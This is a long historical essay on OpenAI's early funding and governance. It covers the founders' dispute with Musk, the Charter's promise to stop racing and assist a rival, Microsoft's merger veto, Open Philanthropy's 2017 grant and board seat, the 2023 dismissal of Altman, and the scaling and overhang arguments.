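Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September, a day after considering their final commitment, they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, because taking their own success seriously had seemed "hubristic". Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them how much absolute control mattered to him. He had told them that their greatest power was the ability to leave. They answered that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and they thought it a bad idea to create a structure that made one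 possible.

They also said they had not objected sooner because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and they had thought their shares were good enough, "so why worry?" This is unusually direct evidence of motivated reasoning, which outsiders usually have to guess at, because two of the decision-makers described their own in writing to the people they were negotiating with. They also corrected it in time, without any new research, by asking what would happen if they succeeded.

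Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

That winter the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about the idea, and Musk rejected it on 31 January 2018. The same day Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at his car company, Tesla, sent him an analysis that night. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and Google's parent company made roughly $20 billion a year in profit. Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash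 cow". OpenAI would help Tesla build self-driving cars, and sales of the cars would pay for AI research.

Karpathy also warned in his email that a laboratory that could not seriously compete but kept publishing its research might be "making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and use it at a larger scale. He added that if OpenAI became a for-profit company, its investors might push it in the wrong directions. Strategic research is supposed to produce points like these, and an engineer wrote them in an evening. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever four hours later, so they had the warning about investors more than a year before they took any investment.

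They did not want to join Tesla, and had objected in September that its duty to shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission. Musk left the board in February 2018 and told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, the only company he thought could raise enough money. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept a private journal during these months, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit. In an entry from late summer 2017, he wrote that this was the only chance to get away from Musk, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). Local News Matters reported that Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial, and that Musk's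 lawyer pressed him in court to admit that building such a fortune was far outside OpenAI's mission.

Brockman and Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding documents. In his entry for 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because if OpenAI became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

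OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer extracts to put these lines in context. In them, Brockman lists three options: a b-corp with suitable controls, a well-funded non-profit, or quitting with Sutskever to do their own thing. Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong to push Musk out. By OpenAI's account, the two men never made the commitment Musk had asked for. Fortune reports that Brockman and Altman had assured Musk in a meeting that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, and that Brockman wrote his line about a lie afterwards.

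Brockman's private journal is better evidence of his motives than testimony, because he was not writing to persuade a jury. But lawyers on both sides chose the extracts, and the two most damaging lines need context. Brockman wrote about becoming a billionaire in the same passage as escaping one man's control, and it is impossible to say which mattered more to him; he may not have known himself. He also wrote that converting without Musk would be wrong, yet sixteen months later he and other leaders set up a for-profit company. By then, Musk had left and had told them to raise the billions.

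The best-known passages deal with money, control and fairness to Musk. In them, Brockman worried about what would happen if Musk started a competitor, but he does not seem to have asked how Google would react to a much richer OpenAI.

### What OpenAI promised about racing

In an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He wanted OpenAI to do more work on safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed elsewhere, and to try its best to remain a non-profit.

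These promises appear under the heading "Moral high ground", which Brockman called "our biggest tool". Earlier in the same email he proposed to build custom chips, a massive data centre and the best software team, and to grow from about 40 people to 900 by the end of 2020. He expected OpenAI to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. If he believed that, the promises were consistent with the expansion, since a laboratory that is about to solve safety has good reason to get ahead. But the forecast was wrong, and it also supported his case for expanding.

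The OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles from April 2018, set a rule to address the worry about racing. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". Musk replied "Sounds fine" to the draft Altman sent him.

The rule addresses the right problem. In the race model, the leader cuts its precautions only because a hostile follower might overtake it. If the leader knew the follower would stand aside, it could take every precaution, and the chance of disaster would fall to zero. Few companies have ever promised anything like this, and the people who wrote the rule almost certainly understood races.

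But the leader has to believe OpenAI's promise to help, and OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was value-aligned. In 2018 the most likely leader was DeepMind, which could hardly count on OpenAI's help. Six months earlier, Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that they, too, feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. The promise also applied only near the end of the race. Until then, according to the Charter, OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A laboratory that follows both parts of the Charter develops AI as fast as it can until a rival is about to win, which keeps the leader's margin small for most of the race.

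### The capped-profit company

Altman found a structure that let OpenAI take investment and still claim to serve the mission. OpenAI LP, announced in March 2019, was a company controlled by the non-profit's board. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit owned anything beyond that. A $10 million investment could therefore return up to $1 billion. A year earlier, according to Zilis, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times.

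Investors and employees also had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In the announcement, OpenAI repeated its promise about racing in stronger words, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing.

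The cap gave rivals less reason to fear losing the race to OpenAI, because most of the wealth from AGI would go to a charity. Bostrom had seen the same advantage in openness. But below the cap, an extra dollar of profit was worth as much to an investor as in any other company, so the cap did little to reduce the pressure for speed. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and wrote that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

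Microsoft had not always been keen. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, heard about the commercial plan in March 2018 and wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had paid for an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". By June 2019 he had looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models, and told Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted to invest. OpenAI's founders had set out to counterbalance Google, and Microsoft, their largest backer, invested for a similar reason, though it was thinking of its own business.

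An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 gave the limited partners, the outside investors in OpenAI LP, approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included any merger. They voted in proportion to the money they had invested, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of it. In March OpenAI had said that it was willing to merge with a safer rival at its investors' expense, but by July Microsoft could block such a merger.

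Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal, with the merge-and-assist clause at the top. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found Microsoft's veto in the text. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. He later founded a competitor, so he is not a neutral witness, but the memo confirms that the veto existed.

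A veto over mergers would not by itself have forced OpenAI to keep racing, since OpenAI could have stopped work without merging with anyone. But stopping would have meant disappointing the company that supplied its computers and nearly all of its investment.

OpenAI dropped other limits over the next few years. When the Microsoft deal was announced, OpenAI said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It would license some of its technology to Microsoft instead. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022 staff cited $100 million in revenue more often than any other goal. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's partnerships at the time, testified that Altman had called the target important for getting Microsoft's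 next investment. ChatGPT came out that November, and in January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for it.

In 2025 the capped-profit company became an ordinary public benefit corporation. According to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview about the restructuring, the promise to stop and assist remains binding.

### What the trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had used money given for one purpose for another. He asked for up to $134 billion to go to OpenAI's non-profit arm, for the removal of both men, and for a reversal of the 2025 conversion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft was also a defendant.

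The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the outcome neither vindicates nor condemns OpenAI's conduct. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal.

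It isn't clear that there was a trust to breach. In an earlier ruling, Gonzalez Rogers called that question "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts. A donor who wanted OpenAI to remain a non-profit could have made that a condition in a gift agreement in 2015, when the founders needed the money and would probably have signed.

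The documents and testimony are more useful than the verdict, because nobody asked the jury whether OpenAI had made AI more dangerous. Charity law protects a donor's purpose, and a laboratory can honor that purpose while speeding up an AI race. The documents and testimony show that the founders were discussing sums in the billions by the summer of 2017, and that Musk wanted a for-profit company as long as he controlled it. Sutskever told the jury that progress in AI takes "a big computer", and dated the talk of a for-profit to the Dota victory. O'Brien (2026) writes in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that it is still disputed whether profit was the main motive, but that the costs clearly limited what OpenAI could do.

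### If the founders had known the price

If Musk and Altman had known in 2015 what Sutskever would write in July 2017, they could not have promised in good faith to compete with Google using donations. On this reading, founding OpenAI as a non-profit was an honest mistake about a technical fact, and everything after 2017 was an attempt to correct it.

There is good evidence that this was a failure of strategic knowledge. All four founders changed their minds about the non-profit structure within weeks of learning how much the computing power would cost. The cost was high because researchers had recently learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, which no strategy paper written in 2014 would have mentioned. But there had been a strong hint. DeepMind, the leading AGI laboratory, had already found independence too expensive, and Hassabis had sold it to Google partly to get computing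 power. Musk, as a rival bidder, was in a good position to know that.

It is less clear that knowing the cost would have kept OpenAI out of the race. Musk recommended an ordinary company in November 2015, before anyone had estimated the cost, and the obvious response to needing $10 billion is to look for investors sooner. A company with investors from the start would have been more honest. It might also have been weaker, because it could not have asked researchers to turn down Google's salaries to work for a charity. In that case, knowing the cost would have reduced the harm by making OpenAI less attractive to idealists. Alternatively, Musk, as the richest founder, might have got the control he wanted as early as 2015, when nobody was ready to object.

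Ignorance of the cost also cannot explain what happened after 2017. By the spring of 2018 the founders knew the cost, had written down the danger of racing, and had received Karpathy's warning about investors. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. With tens of millions a year in donations, it could have stopped competing at the frontier and instead worked on safety, tested other companies' systems or advised governments. The cost made the non-profit unworkable only for people determined to stay in front, and Sutskever's list of requirements in July 2017 began with "have the best AI results each year".

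The founders compromised their commitments when keeping them would have meant losing their place in the race. They had intended to do their best to remain a non-profit, but gave that up to get investment. They had promised to merge with a safer rival, but accepted a veto over mergers in return for $1 billion. Incentives explain this better than ignorance does, though the main incentive seems to have been getting ahead of Google, with personal wealth second. The founders did refuse Musk's terms even though they lost their largest donor as a result, which suggests that principle could outweigh money. But refusing also served their own interests, because it kept them in control of the laboratory.

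An honest disagreement about strategy could have produced the same decisions. Someone who believed that Google alone would probably create a dictatorship, and that OpenAI was close to solving safety, should have taken Microsoft's money. Better analysis might have weakened the second belief and given the Charter a better trigger. The founders tied their promise to stop to a rival's progress, which they could always dispute. They could have tied it to their own finances instead, for instance by agreeing to leave the frontier if staying there meant giving an investor a veto over safety commitments. They would have noticed that this condition was met in June 2019, because Amodei was reading the veto provision aloud.

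Even a board that enforced such a rule might have gained only a delay, because OpenAI's most valuable people were free to leave. Brockman had already listed quitting to start something new as the third option in his journal, and investors were eager to fund him and Sutskever. Musk planned to build AGI at Tesla, and Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself. A new company would have needed perhaps a year or two to hire a team and find computers, and it would have started without the non-profit's reputation.

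## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then still a pure non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board. The grant came with no shares, so neither Open Philanthropy nor Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for it, stood to make money from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also employed staff to research where money would do the most good.

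### What Open Philanthropy expected

OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered a larger arrangement, with a partnership and $10 million a year for OpenAI to spend as it liked. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which OpenAI staff reviewed before publication, that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. Karnofsky would oversee safety and governance work with one other director and visit about once a week. He planned to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and "high-quality basic research".

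Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to any lab that employed top researchers, was advancing the field and was trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. It thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably be "extraordinarily important" and have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Because it believed nobody could plan well for events ten years away, a role inside OpenAI seemed more useful than any single research project.

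These forecasts were very good, but knowing that a laboratory will matter doesn't settle whether funding it makes the world safer. The write-up has no section on the grant's risks and does not mention racing. Open Philanthropy noted that it had disagreed with OpenAI about openness and might again. In a footnote, it also worried about grantees that depend too heavily on one funder, but thought OpenAI had enough other income.

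Open Philanthropy almost certainly knew about the danger of a race. It listed Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* among its sources, and Karnofsky had questioned MIRI about its strategy in 2013 and read drafts of Altman's blog posts in 2015. Open Philanthropy wrote that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult", so the staff may have discussed racing privately and decided that influence was worth the risk.

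### The advisers in the house

At the end of the write-up, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Publishing this was honest, but it did not make the advice independent. Open Philanthropy's view that OpenAI was one of the two leading laboratories rested "in large part" on what its technical advisers thought, and OpenAI was paying two of them. They were right about that, but whether OpenAI ought to grow was a much more awkward question to put to them. If Karnofsky had concluded that it shouldn't, he would have had to tell his housemates that their employer was making the world more dangerous. Moskovitz also had a tie to OpenAI, since Altman had proposed him in 2015 as one of the five people who would govern it.

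The same ties gave Karnofsky better information than most funders have. Amodei and Christiano were among the few machine-learning researchers who took the danger seriously, so a funder seeking expert advice would have wanted to hear from them anyway. I doubt the friendships decided the matter, but they probably made it much easier to approve the grant than to reject it.

### Hoffman's objection and the replies

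Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano, published a case against the grant, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, within weeks of the announcement. He argued that having a close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous. He thought it more likely, though, that neither laboratory's work would lead to superintelligence, in which case OpenAI would do harm by drawing money, recruits and Karnofsky's time away from groups such as MIRI and FHI. Hoffman had also asked many people who worried about AI risk, and none would defend the original plan for OpenAI as their own opinion.

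Some readers replied that OpenAI existed to balance power and had never been mainly about alignment. One thought removing OpenAI would change little, because the real race would be between secret American and Chinese government projects. Another answered, consistent with the race model, that a race with fewer contenders is easier to settle by negotiation, or at least to hold at a cautious standoff.

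The reply closest to Open Philanthropy's own reasoning was that people like Christiano could make OpenAI safer from the inside, and that more of them might have enough influence to matter. Hoffman thought this could work only if everyone openly acknowledged that the original plan was bad for safety. A large grant with a friendly write-up made that acknowledgement less likely.

By 19 April, Hoffman (2017) had turned to the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Some people thought $30 million was cheap, because it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. Hoffman replied that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. A donor who looked into AI safety a year later would see the grant and assume that the experts approved. One commenter doubted that OpenAI needed the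 help, since it had famous founders and was already hiring the people it wanted.

Another commenter pointed out that the $1 billion was only pledged and that $30 million might be a much larger share of what OpenAI actually had. Hoffman answered that in that case his first objection applied, because the grant would substantially enlarge an organisation that increased the risk.

### Three per cent or twenty-three

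The commenter was right about the money. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the non-profit's tax filings. I calculated the grant's share from the three $10 million payments that TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) dates to 2017, 2018 and 2019.

| Year | Donations | Spending | Grant as a share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | none |
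| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 30% |
| 2020–2021 | $2.7 million | $14.4 million | none |
| Total | $133.2 million | $109.1 million | 22.5% |

Spending collapsed in 2019 because most of the staff had moved to the new capped-profit company. The donation total is consistent with OpenAI's (2024) figures of under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else. The donors had publicly committed $1 billion but never came close to giving that much. According to TechCrunch, at least one donor named at the launch, Y Combinator's research arm, gave nothing.

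The difference matters because the case for the grant depended on its marginal effect. A funder can reason that a laboratory will go ahead regardless, that the grant speeds it up only slightly, and that a board seat is worth this small cost. Suppose the risk from OpenAI grows in proportion to its budget. Let s be the grant's share of that budget, r the fraction of the money that others would have supplied anyway, and i the fraction of OpenAI's risk that the board seat removes. The grant then makes the world safer only if

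i > s × (1 − r).

If nobody would have replaced the money, Karnofsky had to reduce OpenAI's risk by at least 3% on the first figure and 22.5% on the second. A director who visited weekly might plausibly manage 3%, but 22.5% is a lot to ask of one person. If others would have replaced half the money, the requirements fall to 1.5% and about 11%, respectively.

Counting Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 would bring the grant's share back below 3%. But by then donations had kept OpenAI going for more than three years, so the early money probably had more effect per dollar.

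Open Philanthropy could not have known in March 2017 how much OpenAI would eventually raise, but it could have asked for the accounts, and perhaps did. They would have shown that the promised $30 million was more than twice what OpenAI had received in donations in all of 2016, and that one year's payment would have covered nearly 90% of that year's spending. The appropriate figure for the decision was therefore much closer to a quarter than to 3%.

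### Whether other money would have come

Moskovitz defended the grant in an online discussion in 2023. After going back to messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. He was plainly right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. He thought that without it OpenAI would most likely have had less cash, and would therefore have raised money from investors and set up its for-profit company sooner. He hoped the grant had "actually slowed acceleration".

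The tax filings make this plausible. At the end of 2018, after two payments from Open Philanthropy, the non-profit had net assets of only $2.2 million. Without the $20 million it would have been about $18 million short, unless it had spent less or found another donor. OpenAI was spending about $4.3 million a month that year, so the whole grant covered about seven months of spending. Other people were also willing to help. When Musk withheld funding during the 2017 negotiations, LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations, and the following year his foundation put $50 million into the new company.

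One participant in the discussion doubted that OpenAI could have raised the money so easily. He argued that frontier research is partly luck, like drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and perhaps one ball in a hundred is a result impressive enough to bring in large investors. In this example, the grant's effect depends on how much other money OpenAI had. With $1 billion, OpenAI would almost certainly find a winning ball without the grant's 30 extra draws. With $103 million from other donors, those draws raise its chance from about 64% to 74%.

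The urn example exaggerates how hard it would have been to replace the grant money, because investors often back a laboratory on a good story and modest early results. By August 2017, OpenAI could show them its Dota victory. The argument that someone else would have provided the money is therefore fairly strong, at least after the first year. The same argument is much weaker for Open Philanthropy's endorsement, because no other charitable funder had comparable standing among people who worried about AI.

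### Karnofsky's change of mind and the pull of prestige

Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and was unconvinced for years. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, he objected that an AGI set to maximise a supposedly friendly goal would be extraordinarily dangerous, and that the Institute had neglected AI that works as a tool rather than as an agent with its own goals. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* were still debating these objections in 2017. One commenter pointed out that MIRI agreed with the first objection, and that the difficulty of specifying a safe goal was among its main reasons for concern.

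Karnofsky later said the arguments had mattered less to him than who accepted them. The most important thing he knew about MIRI was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed it, and many of the people he talked to thought its views were silly. He changed his mind after *Superintelligence* persuaded prominent people, including some machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015.

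Critics in the AI safety field have argued that he changed his conclusion but kept the method that had misled him, and so gave money to prestigious recipients. The sums fit this account. Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute about $1 million in 2015. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to MIRI, which had argued for years that AI was worth worrying about, and about ten times as much to a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. One of its staff argued that year against giving MIRI much more, partly because few AI researchers supported MIRI's approach, though most AI researchers did not yet take AGI seriously.

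Other explanations also fit. A commenter on *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* suggested that machine-learning researchers cost more than mathematicians, and OpenAI did pay Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016. That explains why OpenAI could use the money, but Open Philanthropy had said it was mainly paying for a partnership. Open Philanthropy's worry about grantees becoming dependent on it probably explains more. A $30 million grant would have made MIRI dependent, and a funder that avoids this will give its largest grants to organisations that are already large.

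Relying on endorsements is reasonable for a funder who cannot check the technical arguments, and it eventually led Karnofsky to the right view of the danger. But it was a poor guide to this grant. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether a laboratory does good work, but has no special knowledge of how rivals will react when the laboratory gets more money. By giving so much weight to technical experts, Open Philanthropy gained technical knowledge but little strategic knowledge.

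More money for MIRI would not necessarily have fixed this, since MIRI had largely given up strategic research by then. It would have been better to compare the grant with funding strategic research directly. At an assumed $150,000 per researcher per year, $30 million would have paid for 200 years of work. The field could not have found enough qualified people to spend that much quickly, but a tenth of it would have made a large difference because so few people worked on strategy.

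### What the seat bought

OpenAI's 2017 tax filing lists five directors, including Karnofsky, Musk and Altman. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, and during those years OpenAI adopted its Charter, created the capped-profit company and accepted Microsoft's veto over mergers. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to show what any one director changed, and that he was unsure how much he could legally disclose. Karnofsky may have prevented worse decisions, but outsiders cannot check this, and the public record contains no clear example.

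Open Philanthropy had some leverage because it paid in instalments, and the last $10 million fell due in 2019, the year of the Microsoft deal. It could have made each payment depend on written terms, such as a right to approve changes in OpenAI's structure, since Karnofsky was known to dislike the idea of a for-profit company. OpenAI might have refused. Moskovitz recalled Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not", which suggests that OpenAI could do without the money. But Open Philanthropy would have learned from a refusal how much influence it was really getting.

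Karnofsky left the board because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year, and people have speculated that Karnofsky recommended her. Three other directors left during 2023, leaving a board of six on which four votes were enough to remove the chief executive. The six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora.

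### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman. They announced, with almost no details, that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision just before the public did.

The non-profit's directors had the legal right to do this. Investors in the capped-profit company had no vote on who ran it, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. But Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* describes Microsoft as the most influential party in OpenAI, because the laboratory was spending so much money that it needed a rich long-term partner. Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. On Monday, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft,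 which was also ready to hire their colleagues.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many were loyal to Altman or angry that nobody would explain the decision. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Sutskever signed the letter too, three days after voting for the dismissal. Emmett Shear, the board's second interim chief executive, served only briefly and was paid $3,720, according to the non-profit's tax filing.

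OpenAI announced Altman's return late on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, the directors most closely associated with concern about AI risk, left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined.

A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But trust and safety are hard to separate here, because part-time directors can oversee a laboratory only if its chief executive tells them what it is doing. Toner later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

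When executives warned during the crisis that the board might destroy the company, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. She was right under the Charter, because OpenAI's first duty was to humanity, not its investors. But the replacement argument was unusually strong that weekend because Microsoft had already offered every employee a job. They would have continued their work there with the same skills, plenty of computing power and no non-profit overseeing them.

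The directors might have won if they had published their reasons, found a successor whom the staff respected and spoken to Microsoft first. But Microsoft's computers and the employees' shares would still have given Altman an advantage. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wanted a board seat because it thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily important. It could have worked out from that forecast that, if OpenAI did become so important, other people would have a great deal to lose from anything the board did to slow it down, and a vote on a charity's board would give less control when it mattered most.

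## Safety researchers, language models and Anthropic, 2018–2023

Three years before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a group of OpenAI researchers gave up on changing the company from the inside and left to found Anthropic. Many of them worked on safety, and several had built the language models that made OpenAI valuable. They knew the arguments about races and had watched Microsoft get its veto. If strategic knowledge is enough to prevent a backfire, these researchers should have been able to avoid one.

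### From backflips to GPT-3

When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on human judgements, which are expensive to collect. He hoped to prove them wrong and then move on to harder problems, such as how people can judge the work of a system more capable than they are. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of a simulation. In one early experiment, people taught a simulated figure to do backflips by picking the better of two short clips. Christiano (2023) writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the project went surprisingly well.

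Language was the obvious next step because people can discuss their values in words. Christiano's first prototype, in mid-2017, did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was more convinced that language mattered, and his team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019.

The models of the time were too weak for the research. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Irving told Mallaby that they had struggled to make models obey instructions and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes both remarks.

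GPT-1 was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and then to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Mallaby's biography of Hassabis says Christiano supported aggressive scaling. But Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI. This account is a recollection from years later, and Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there. If it is accurate, Amodei heard an objection from one of the best-informed people in the field.

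Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips at once, when a few dozen counted as a lot. In *Empire of AI*, Hao reports that many colleagues doubted it would work and that some argued for a more gradual approach. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed Amodei. Microsoft supplied the chips. Bill Gates had resisted the company's investment in OpenAI until researchers there showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019. Amodei had justified GPT-2 partly as a tool for safety research, and it helped to bring in the money for a much bigger model.

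In January 2020 Amodei's team published its "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters. A company could now estimate the results of a huge training run before paying for it. henryaj argues that without the scaling laws nobody would have been willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The team apparently saw the danger. Ngo first wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold the paper back, but retracted this after readers pointed to evidence that the team had delayed publication by about six months.

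Amodei argued that safety research needed more capable models, and that OpenAI should get well ahead of its rivals and then take its time before releasing anything. He was partly right about the research, since RLHF on language models needs models capable enough to be worth correcting. But Christiano had expected the methods meant to follow RLHF to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he later said he had underestimated the model size they needed by a factor of about a hundred. GPT-3 therefore helped alignment researchers less than he had hoped.

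The plan to get ahead and then wait depended on OpenAI keeping its models private, which Amodei did not control. In June 2020 OpenAI announced a service that let other companies build products on GPT-3.

### The overhang argument

Christiano has recalled that another argument for speed was fairly common at OpenAI in its early days. It concerns an "overhang", a stock of unused potential that somebody could suddenly exploit:

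1. AI progress depends on several inputs, including chips, money, algorithms and people who believe the work is worth paying for.
2. If developers hold back on one input, such as spending, the others keep improving. Chips get cheaper every year, for example.
3. When somebody finally decides to spend heavily, AI could go from weak to dangerous in a few months.
4. Most of the useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so it matters a great deal how long that stage lasts.
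5. Developers who care about safety should therefore use up the potential early, so that progress is slower later.

Christiano applied this to the cost of training. He would rather the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If it costs $1 billion, a rich company can use ten times as much computing power by spending $10 billion. If it already costs $10 billion, the same increase takes $100 billion, and a company that cannot raise this has to wait for better chips. If the computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the wait would be almost seven years.

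Ngo objected that things take time, so people who start earlier normally get further. One reader replied that the argument is about the speed of progress at a given level of ability, not on a given date. Pushing early could bring dangerous AI closer and still make the last stage longer.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more a month is worth in the last stage than earlier. If an early push brings dangerous AI forward by two years and adds three months to the last stage, each added month has to be worth more than eight ordinary ones. Christiano would probably accept a high ratio, since he thinks people were doing little to reduce the risk in a typical week of 2018. But the two lost years would also have given a very small field time to grow before the last stage began.

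The argument also assumes that chip production does not respond much to demand, but companies that want more chips pay for more factories. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Ngo also remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have enlarged the overhang.

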